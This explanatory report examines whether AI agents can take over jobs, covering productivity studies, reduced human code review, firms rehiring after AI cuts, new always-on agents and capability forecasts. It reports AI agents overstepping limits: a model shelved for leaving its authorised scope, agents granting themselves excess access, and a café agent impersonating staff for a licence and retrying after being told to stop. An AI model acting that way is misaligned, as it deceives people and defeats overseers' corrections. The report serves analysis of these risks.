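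The gains were also larger in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. We would expect this difference if agents lack the knowledge that experienced staff have, because old code is full of decisions that nobody wrote down. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, which may have made them easier for agents.

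### What happened to the checking

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by letting software do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

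Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and bug fixes did not become noticeably more common after AI-written changes. This suggests that some of the company's earlier human checking was unnecessary, which supports the slow adoption explanation. But these measures would miss faults that take months to appear, or code that becomes harder to maintain.

Human review has also become rarer in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of those from developers who run fleets of agents. In early 2024, before such agents were in use, people reviewed only about 50% of these developers' pull requests, so agents can't explain the whole difference.

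He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because the company had many new projects and put no limit on spending. Its spending on the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

### Why ten times faster becomes 1.8 times

An agent can speed up part of a job much more than it speeds up the whole job. Suppose an accounts clerk spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on routine invoices, and an agent makes that work ten times faster. The invoices now take 2 hours, but everything else still takes 20. The week's work takes 22 hours, so the clerk is 40 ÷ 22 ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

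In general, if an agent makes a share f of the working time s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

| Share of the job that the agent speeds up | Ten times faster | Instant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

An agent that handles only half of the clerk's job can at most double the clerk's speed, however much the agent improves. Checking its work reduces the gain further. If the clerk spends 4 hours a week checking the agent's invoices, the clerk's total is 26 hours and the speedup falls to about 1.5 times.

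A firm with five such clerks would have 5 × 26 = 130 hours of work left each week, which four of them could do, so it would not need the fifth.

### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same effect among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed.

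| Measure | Increase with all the AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The increase shrinks because people still have to review the code, test it and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues describe how well one input can replace another by a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. This is low, meaning that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights for code (X) and human effort (H), the output of one stage of production would be

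(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1 and AI multiplies the code by ten, output rises to only 1.26. This calculation assumes equal weights for simplicity, but the gain would have a ceiling with any weights.

The number of new apps grew in most of the four marketplaces that the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not grow in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may take a long time to find them.

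In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer attributes the bottlenecks partly to procedures that firms designed before AI. Demirer recommends smaller teams and more staff for the later stages. But he says people have to do some of the remaining work because AI is bad at it, and he expects AI to relieve bottlenecks only where they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Such knowledge is much of what Patel thinks agents lack.

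The 30% figure may also understate what agents could do. Eastwood notes that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because their makers designed them so that they cannot publish software directly. Low output at the release stage can therefore reflect a limit on what an agent is allowed to do, as well as a lack of skill or slow adoption by employers.

### Firms that cut staff and changed their minds

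Cases where a firm has replaced staff with AI offer a more direct test. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service roles in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was asking people to work overtime. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* reports that the bank reversed the cuts on 21 August and admitted that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

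The bank had misjudged how much work would remain for people. It abandoned the attempt within weeks, so the case doesn't show whether the bot would have handled the work after a longer reorganisation.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, persisted for much longer. It had claimed that AI could do the work of 700 employees, but in 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality", according to VICE's *This Company Replaced Workers With AI. Now They’re Looking for Humans Again*. Klarna still uses AI for routine enquiries and people for complicated ones. Its experience supports the missing-ability explanation better than the bank's does, because Klarna had time and strongly wanted the system to work. But it used a chatbot from 2025 or earlier, and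 today's agents are far more capable.

People often cite Ford as a third example. Over three years, it hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short, which is not simply a case of dismissing staff and rehiring them. Thubron explains in *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* that much of the engineers' experience was undocumented, so it was missing from the tools' training data. Patel's argument and the modest gains in old code also concern undocumented knowledge.

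It is hard to know how common such reversals are, as the Associated Press points out in Boston 25 News' *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*. Firms rarely publicise them, and a replacement that works makes a less surprising story. The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed about 2,000 US hiring managers, and 32% said that their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI and later rehired for it. Among those who had rehired, the most common reasons were these, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*:

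- 40% cited institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace.
- 38% had needed more human oversight or quality control than they expected.
- 35% had seen smaller productivity gains than they expected.

Robert Half earns money when firms hire people, so it has an interest in the result. The managers may also have preferred to blame the technology rather than their own planning. Still, their most common answer is what we would expect if Patel is right.

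IBM's AskHR assistant resolves 94% of routine personnel queries, and people handle the other 6%, which include cases that need ethical judgement.

### Agents that stay switched on

In autumn 2026, several companies launched agents that keep working in the background and remember their users between tasks. These products are an attempt to supply memory, if that is what agents lack. The prices below come from Kiplinger, a financial advice publisher.

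| Agent | Launch | What its maker offers | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Gemini agent | October 2026 | An assistant or team member that works on a goal for several days | Private preview at launch |
| Microsoft Autopilot | September 2026, after a first version called Scout in June | An agent that acts without waiting for a prompt | Scout required enrolment in a special programme |
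| Anthropic's Claude Duet | Autumn 2026 | An always-on personal assistant | From $20 a month |
| OpenAI Dots | September 2026 | An always-on personal assistant | From $100 a month |
| Meta's Muse | September 2026 | A personal assistant with its own computer in the cloud | Free and paid plans |

Google makes the boldest claim about memory. CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026) quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as writing, "You never have to re-brief it". If that is true, Google has fixed the forgetting that Karpathy complained about a year earlier.

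kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-сотрудника — Gemini agent* describes four kinds of memory in the product. One holds the current task, one holds facts about documents and people, one holds ways of working and skills the agent has taught itself, and one records its past actions. These resemble the stored records, notes and skills that researchers have already tested, with mixed results. A longer list of memory types does not show that the agent stores the right things or uses them at the right time.

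Microsoft similarly promises that its Autopilots learn how a person works and then act without prompting, according to TechRadar's *'A new category of agents'* (2026). Meta's claims are more about persistence. Rzeczpospolita's *Google i Meta pokazały właśnie, jak autonomiczne agenty mogą zmienić obraz* reports that when Muse had to buy a car in a trial, it contacted more than 200 dealers and negotiated with them in parallel. No human buyer would do that, but buying a car is still a single task with a clear goal.

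Kiplinger's overview of these products cites no independent test of their memory or of how long they can work unsupervised. The closest independent evidence comes from tests of the underlying models. Muse, for example, uses Meta's Muse Spark model, which left most OSWorld 2.0 workflows incomplete. Most of the products had also been on sale for less than three months by late November 2026, so their performance over six months in a job was not yet known.

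If these agents disappoint, their employers' IT systems may be partly to blame. Kiplinger lists cost, poor data, security and trust as the main obstacles. It also says old IT systems often split a firm's data into separate stores, which can make even a capable agent stall. In a survey by the software company SAS and the research firm IDC, the share of Polish firms using agents fell from 65.2% to 30.2%, Rzeczpospolita reports. IDC's analysts interpret this as firms becoming more selective, but the drop could also reflect disappointment with what the agents could do.

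### Authority and accountability

An employer with a skilled agent and a suitable role for it may still refuse to give it the role, because employers also need workers who stay within their authority and someone accountable for mistakes. For example, an accounts clerk may be allowed to pay invoices up to £500 but have to ask about larger ones. A clerk who split a £900 invoice in two to avoid asking would be in trouble even if the supplier was owed the money.

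In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The later GPT-6.2 Astra's high score on Agents' Last Exam would not reassure an employer that it stays within scope, because that test grades the finished work.

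Rare mistakes of this kind can outweigh the savings from routine work. Suppose an agent saves £2 on every invoice but occasionally makes an unauthorised payment that costs the firm £15,000. The firm loses money if this happens more than once in every 7,500 invoices.

At 200 invoices a week, it would take more than two years to confirm that the agent is that safe. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 7,500 would require 22,500 invoices without a single such payment. A cautious firm could wait that long without being slow to adapt or doubting the agent's skill.

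The firm could not prove a new clerk's honesty this way either, but it can check references, and the clerk knows that the firm can dismiss them or take them to court. An agent faces no such consequences, so responsibility falls on the manager, the firm or the agent's maker, depending on their contracts and the law.

The makers of workplace agents are trying to make the agents' authority easier to control. StartupCafe's *Google Cloud lansează un agent Gemini AI pentru muncă* (2026) reports that Google's agent can have its own email account and calendar, and works within the access given by the firm that uses it. Microsoft (2026) also gives its agents their own identity, separate from the user's. Sensitive actions can require a person's approval, and Microsoft promises that when an agent acts, users will know "precisely whose authority it carried" (CXM, 2026). But the research firm Forrester,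 in a post that Kiplinger quotes, warns that agents can impersonate each other and give themselves more access than they should have.

Approval by a person settles who is responsible, but it may not prevent many mistakes. In He and colleagues' study, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. A manager who approves 40 payments a day at a glance accepts the blame for them without really checking them, but checking them all properly would mean doing a good part of the clerk's job.

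This third explanation overlaps with the other two, because staying within one's authority is an ability, though Karpathy did not list it, and firms and courts can settle who pays for mistakes without any change to the model. The explanation also has limits, since some employers will give up control when the work is easy to undo. The software company let changes through without human review once its reviewers were overloaded, but a payment to a fraudster is much harder to reverse than a change to a program.

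### Young workers in exposed jobs

If agents were filling many jobs, employment should fall in the occupations where AI can do most of the tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks for this decline in US records from the payroll company ADP. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026.

They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

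Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

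The pattern is consistent with AI replacing written knowledge more easily than experience. Employment of young workers fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and procedures, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. The losses were also concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

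Remote work, rather than AI, may explain much of the decline in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries from 2017 to 2025. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with, so the two effects are easy to confuse. Remote work also makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, which gives firms a reason to hire experienced people.

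When Lambert and Schindler analyzed AI and remote work separately, a large difference in exposure to either predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but AI's effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also supports their result, since the junior share had already fallen by about five points from its 2019 level when ChatGPT appeared, as the newsletter forklightning points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

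The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found persists when they control for remote work, and it kept widening in 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also count young people in work, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires. Remote work could therefore have started the decline, with AI becoming more important later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT.

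Even if AI caused the whole gap, agents may not have taken over any young worker's job. The statistics would look the same if a firm with five clerks hired no school-leaver when one of them retired.

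## Are the gaps likely to close soon?

Payroll records show what firms have done with the agents available so far, but better agents could change what firms do. Several people have predicted when agents will gain the abilities they lack, and the earliest of the predicted dates have now arrived.

| Who and when | Forecast | State in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, 2025 | Reliable computer use by the end of 2026 | Almost certainly too early |
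| Douglas | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Test results do not support it |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that AI can do a small firm's taxes by 2028 | Open |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that AI learns on the job like a person by 2032 | Open, though he now expects faster progress |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Patel | Even odds of such learning by the end of 2028 | Open |
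| Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade to fix agents' main weaknesses | Open, though coding improved within months |

### A tax return as a test of computer use

Douglas and Bricken, both researchers at Anthropic, told Patel to expect reliable computer use by the end of 2026. In their example, a person would say, "Go do my taxes," and the agent would search email, Slack messages and Amazon orders, write to anyone who owed an invoice, decide which purchases were business expenses, ask about doubtful cases and submit the form.

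OSWorld 2.0 includes workflows of this kind, and the best agents still leave more than half of them incomplete. Anyone who let such an agent file a tax return would have to check the return line by line. Douglas and Bricken were right that computer use would improve quickly, but it is not reliable in the sense they meant.

Patel's own forecast for 2028 is about a demanding task, in which an agent does his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing missing receipts. He compared computer use in 2025 to GPT-2, an early language model, and this task to GPT-4, which was released four years after GPT-2.

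A rough extrapolation shows how uncertain the date is. The best agent left 79.4% of OSWorld 2.0 workflows incomplete in June 2026. Suppose that share keeps shrinking by the same proportion each month. Claude Opus 5 has two scores on the October leaderboard, and they lead to very different dates:

| Completed in October | Time for failures to halve | 90% of workflows completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
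| 44.3% | 8 months | Mid-2028 |
| 31.4% | 19 months | Early 2031 |

An unexplained difference between two runs of the same model changes the projected date by almost three years. An agent that completed 90% of these workflows might still not manage Patel's task, because that task takes a person a week, while the median workflow takes 1.6 hours.

### Dates for learning on the job

Patel's forecast for 2032 is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to build continuous learning into current models, but pointed out that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier.

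Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with much of this. In a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he expected AI to manage something like the tax task at about the time Patel predicted. They seriously disagreed only about continual learning. Kokotajlo thought that once AI could outperform the best programmers, it would speed up AI research so much that an advance otherwise due in 2032 might arrive in 2028.

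He did not expect continual learning to arrive all at once. In *AI 2027*, developers fine-tune the model every week, and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. They later replace this makeshift method with a better one. Cursor already updates its coding model more than once a day, but all users get the same update.

Patel has since moved much closer to Kokotajlo. In December 2025 he still thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, in a passage that readers quote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026). Such an AI could presumably learn on the job, so his forecast for continual learning is in effect at least two years earlier than before.

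He has revised his estimate of how quickly researchers will fix current models' weakness at learning, though his opinion of the models has hardly changed. He thinks AI as good as the best people at AI research is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo says he now considers it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He expects this to produce AI that learns quickly and flexibly from all sorts of experience. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher in the same conversation, gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

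They disagree mostly about whether automated research will let each generation of AI develop a better one using the same chips. Neither bases his predicted date on a trend in how well agents learn on the job.

### What Karpathy has said since

Karpathy meant his "decade of agents" partly as a correction to the industry's predictions. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there was "some over-prediction going on in the industry" and that he expected to work with agents for a decade as they improved.

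The first large improvement came within weeks. In November 2025 Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and in December the proportions reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). He still saw serious weaknesses. Agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and they did not ask for clarification or point out inconsistencies. Agents made the same mistakes in OSWorld 2.0 months later.

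In April 2026 he offered an explanation of why coding had improved first. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, posted a text that an AI model had written from his talk and that he had read through. It contains a rough formula for where models become strong:

capability ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Verifiability means that software can check whether an attempt succeeded, so the model can practise. Training attention is how much effort developers put into that kind of task. The factors multiply, so a low value for any one of them limits the result. Coding scores high on all four. An executive assistant's judgement about which callers to put through has economic value, but software cannot easily check it and there is little data on it.

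In October 2026 Karpathy wrote that "the majority of professionals still see only a modest uplift", while a small group was seeing progress accelerate sharply, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. He does not replace his estimate of a decade with another date in any of these statements, but the formula suggests he would expect the gaps to close at different times in different jobs.

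### Misses in both directions

People who work at AI companies have tended to predict these abilities too early. Besides the forecasts by Douglas and Bricken, Anthropic stated in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition of this term, which includes matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and explains why its author was sceptical. The period Anthropic named has only just begun, but most readers would not have pictured an agent that leaves half of its office workflows unfinished.

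Outsiders have also been too optimistic at times. Early in 2026, traders on the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* put the chance that the best automation rate would reach 20% by the end of the year at about 75%. The best published rate is 15.8%, from July. The traders may still be right, because the July results leave out the strongest recent models and the market's rules allow for late test results.

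Coding agents, however, became useful sooner than people expected. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode recorded in July, 80,000 Hours podcast host Wiblin (2026) wrote that very useful agents had arrived about a year sooner than he might have guessed. Overall, the events of 2026 shortened his forecast for human-level AI by about a year.

### What METR's time horizon measures

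Many forecasts of fast progress rely on one measurement by METR. The organisation times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the length of task at which the curve passes through 50%. A simple curve of roughly the right shape is

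success rate = h ÷ (h + t)

where t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon. The table uses a horizon of 16 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task, compared with the horizon | With a 16-hour horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | The same | 16 hours |
| 80% | 1/4 | 4 hours |
| 95% | 1/19 | About 50 minutes |
| 99% | 1/99 | About 10 minutes |

Wiblin says the horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. For a model to complete 16-hour tasks 95% of the time, its horizon would have to be 19 times as long, which would take a little over four doublings, or about 17 months at the current rate. A 99% success rate would take about 27 months. Even if the trend continues, an employer who needs reliability will have to wait until well after the headline figure reaches the length of a working day.

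The measurement also leaves out most of what makes a job different from a task. The tasks have clear instructions so that METR can score the results consistently. The people who set the human times are new to each program's code. Wiblin suggests that somebody who worked with the same code every day might need only a tenth of the time on some tasks. METR's comparison excludes the experience that Patel thinks makes employees valuable, so a longer horizon cannot show that an agent is gaining that experience.

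In 2026 METR also had no standardised tasks hard enough to find the strongest models' limit, according to Wiblin, who says these models often complete tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. This makes the horizon unreliable. If the six longest tasks in a test each take 16 hours, then on the curve above a model with a 40-hour horizon would pass 71% of them, or about four, and a model with an 80-hour horizon would pass 83%, or about five, so one lucky result could double the estimate.

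### Rates of improvement in perception and learning

Perception seems to be improving quickly, although the evidence is thin. If the unverified score for Kimi K2.6 is correct, the gap with adults on BabyVision shrank from 44 points to 26 in about five months. At that rate it would close in another seven months, though progress often slows as scores approach the maximum.

Closing the gap in documents and still images doesn't seem to require a new method. Tools for cropping and measuring already make up for much of what models miss, and developers can reward models for looking at the right part of a picture. Live video and sound are further behind. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game sold on Steam, a computer game store. That would be a good test of perception and computer use together, because many games keep running while the player crops a screenshot.

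There is no comparable trend data for continual learning, because the Continual Learning Bench leaderboard had added no newer models by November 2026. The best system achieved about a quarter of the possible gain, but the test cannot yet show how far newer models are from human level.

AI companies have made stronger claims than these results support. In August 2025 Amodei said that continual learning might be another problem "that is not as difficult as it seems", and Transformer reports that Douglas then predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In December 2025 Patel made a more modest forecast that the companies would release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as progress.

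Their releases fit his forecast better than Douglas's. Google promised an agent that nobody has to brief twice, and several competitors launched assistants that remember their users. These are product announcements, and the measured results, which come from elsewhere, are smaller or narrower. Cursor reported improvements of two or three per cent from retraining on users' reactions, and researchers obtained large gains, but only on short sequences of similar tasks.

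AI companies may be trying to make a separate solution for learning on the job unnecessary. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes their bet that models trained on millions of tasks that software can check will pick up the rest from a long context window. Patel estimates that models in training need about a million times as much data as people do, but the developer pays for that training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

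### The case for fast closure

The best argument that the gaps will close soon is that this has already happened with coding agents. Wiblin knew of no progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles before these agents became useful in December 2025. Developers had trained the models with more data and computing power. As the chance of a mistake at each step fell, handing a whole task to an agent became quicker than doing it yourself. An agent that does accounts could reach the same point without any new method.

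This assumes that accounts work is enough like programming. According to Wiblin, nobody outside the AI companies knows how much practice on checkable tasks improves work that software cannot check. He considers experiments in which agents run small businesses to be among the more informative evidence, and the results so far are poor:

- **A café in Stockholm.** Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, put an agent in charge of it. The agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence. When told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.
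- **A shop in San Francisco.** Another agent handled daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to strategy. The balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.
- **A simulated vending machine.** Models start with $500. The best finished with about $1,000 a year earlier and about $10,000 by July 2026. The test's makers think a good human player could make over $60,000.

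Many new cafés run by people also fail, so the losses alone prove little. The second licence application is more worrying, because the agent found a way round a correction. But the tenfold increase on the vending machine shows that agents can also improve quickly at messier work, at least in a simulation.

A second argument is that AI will find the missing methods itself. Patel's evidence includes a study by METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic examining how AI affects the pace of research there. Anthropic also says that its employees produce eight times as much code as they did 18 months earlier. But code is only one part of research. Anthropic used AI models to compare research directions that Claude Mythos suggested with those its staff had chosen. They rated Claude Mythos's suggestion better in 64% of cases where staff thought they had gone wrong, but in only 20% of cases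 where staff thought they had chosen well.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". If agents cannot hold a job without a new way of learning, the argument that the gaps will close soon depends on AI supplying good ideas as well as fast engineering.

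Research on learning on the job may also be unusually hard to speed up. Suppose a new method needs four rounds, each with two months of design and a six-month trial in an office, for a total of 32 months. If AI makes the design ten times faster, the total is still almost 25 months. Researchers could shorten this by running many trials at once or using simulated offices, but they would have to show that success in a simulation predicts success over six months in a real office.

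The third argument is that workarounds may be enough. Karpathy wants software companies to build for agents, with direct interfaces, machine-readable instructions and set-up that needs no clicking. He found writing one of his own apps easy compared with connecting its payment, login and hosting services. An agent could connect them if the companies providing these services offered suitable interfaces, and they have a good reason to, because customers will increasingly send agents. The maker of an old ordering portal with a few hundred users has much less reason. Workarounds should therefore let agents take over many tasks soon, but whole jobs only where the workarounds cover every important program and piece of knowledge.

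### The case for slow closure

Averages can hide tasks that agents never complete. Wiblin reports that METR's rule of thumb for tasks at a model's 50% horizon is that the model always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the middle group, the average is 1/3 + 1/6 = 50%. Retries help only with the middle group, so an employer trying to automate all of the work would still need people for about a third of it.

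This supports the view that the gaps will close slowly, but only if the last third stays out of reach. A task that one model never completes may be easy for the next. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned to transcribe string quartets within a single generation. But results on AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of work in fields such as product management, suggest that much can remain unsolved. In July the best model met every requirement in only about 3% of the benchmark's tasks.

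A shortage of practice data explains past delays better than it will explain future ones. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that a skill has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that thousands of copies of a model can practise it in identical conditions. Code is ideal for this, but a thousand agents cannot practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers have to build imitations of such sites, which took a lot of human labour when Patel wrote the piece. Coding agents are good at building software, so they will probably reduce this shortage for common programs. Practice data will stay scarce for longer on tasks whose results take months to appear, such as getting a customer to renew a contract.

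The price of running agents is probably not a major obstacle. In an analysis that Wiblin cites, AI completed METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share had not risen as the tasks got longer. The cost of training may be a larger obstacle. In June 2025 Patel wrote that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown more than fourfold a year. Five more years of that growth would require over 1,000 times as much computing power, and he did not think chips, electricity or money would allow it to continue beyond 2030. He concluded that human-level AI would probably arrive this decade or else could take much longer, though new methods might keep progress going with less computing power.

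Developers could also slow down on purpose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all want the ability to pause the most dangerous research together if the evidence justifies it. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for tools to manage the pace. Short delays by one company would not change these forecasts much. For example, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, yet GPT-6.2 Astra led a leaderboard by late November. A coordinated pause of a year or more would make most of the early dates wrong, including Kokotajlo's, which is conditional on nobody substantially slowing the companies down.
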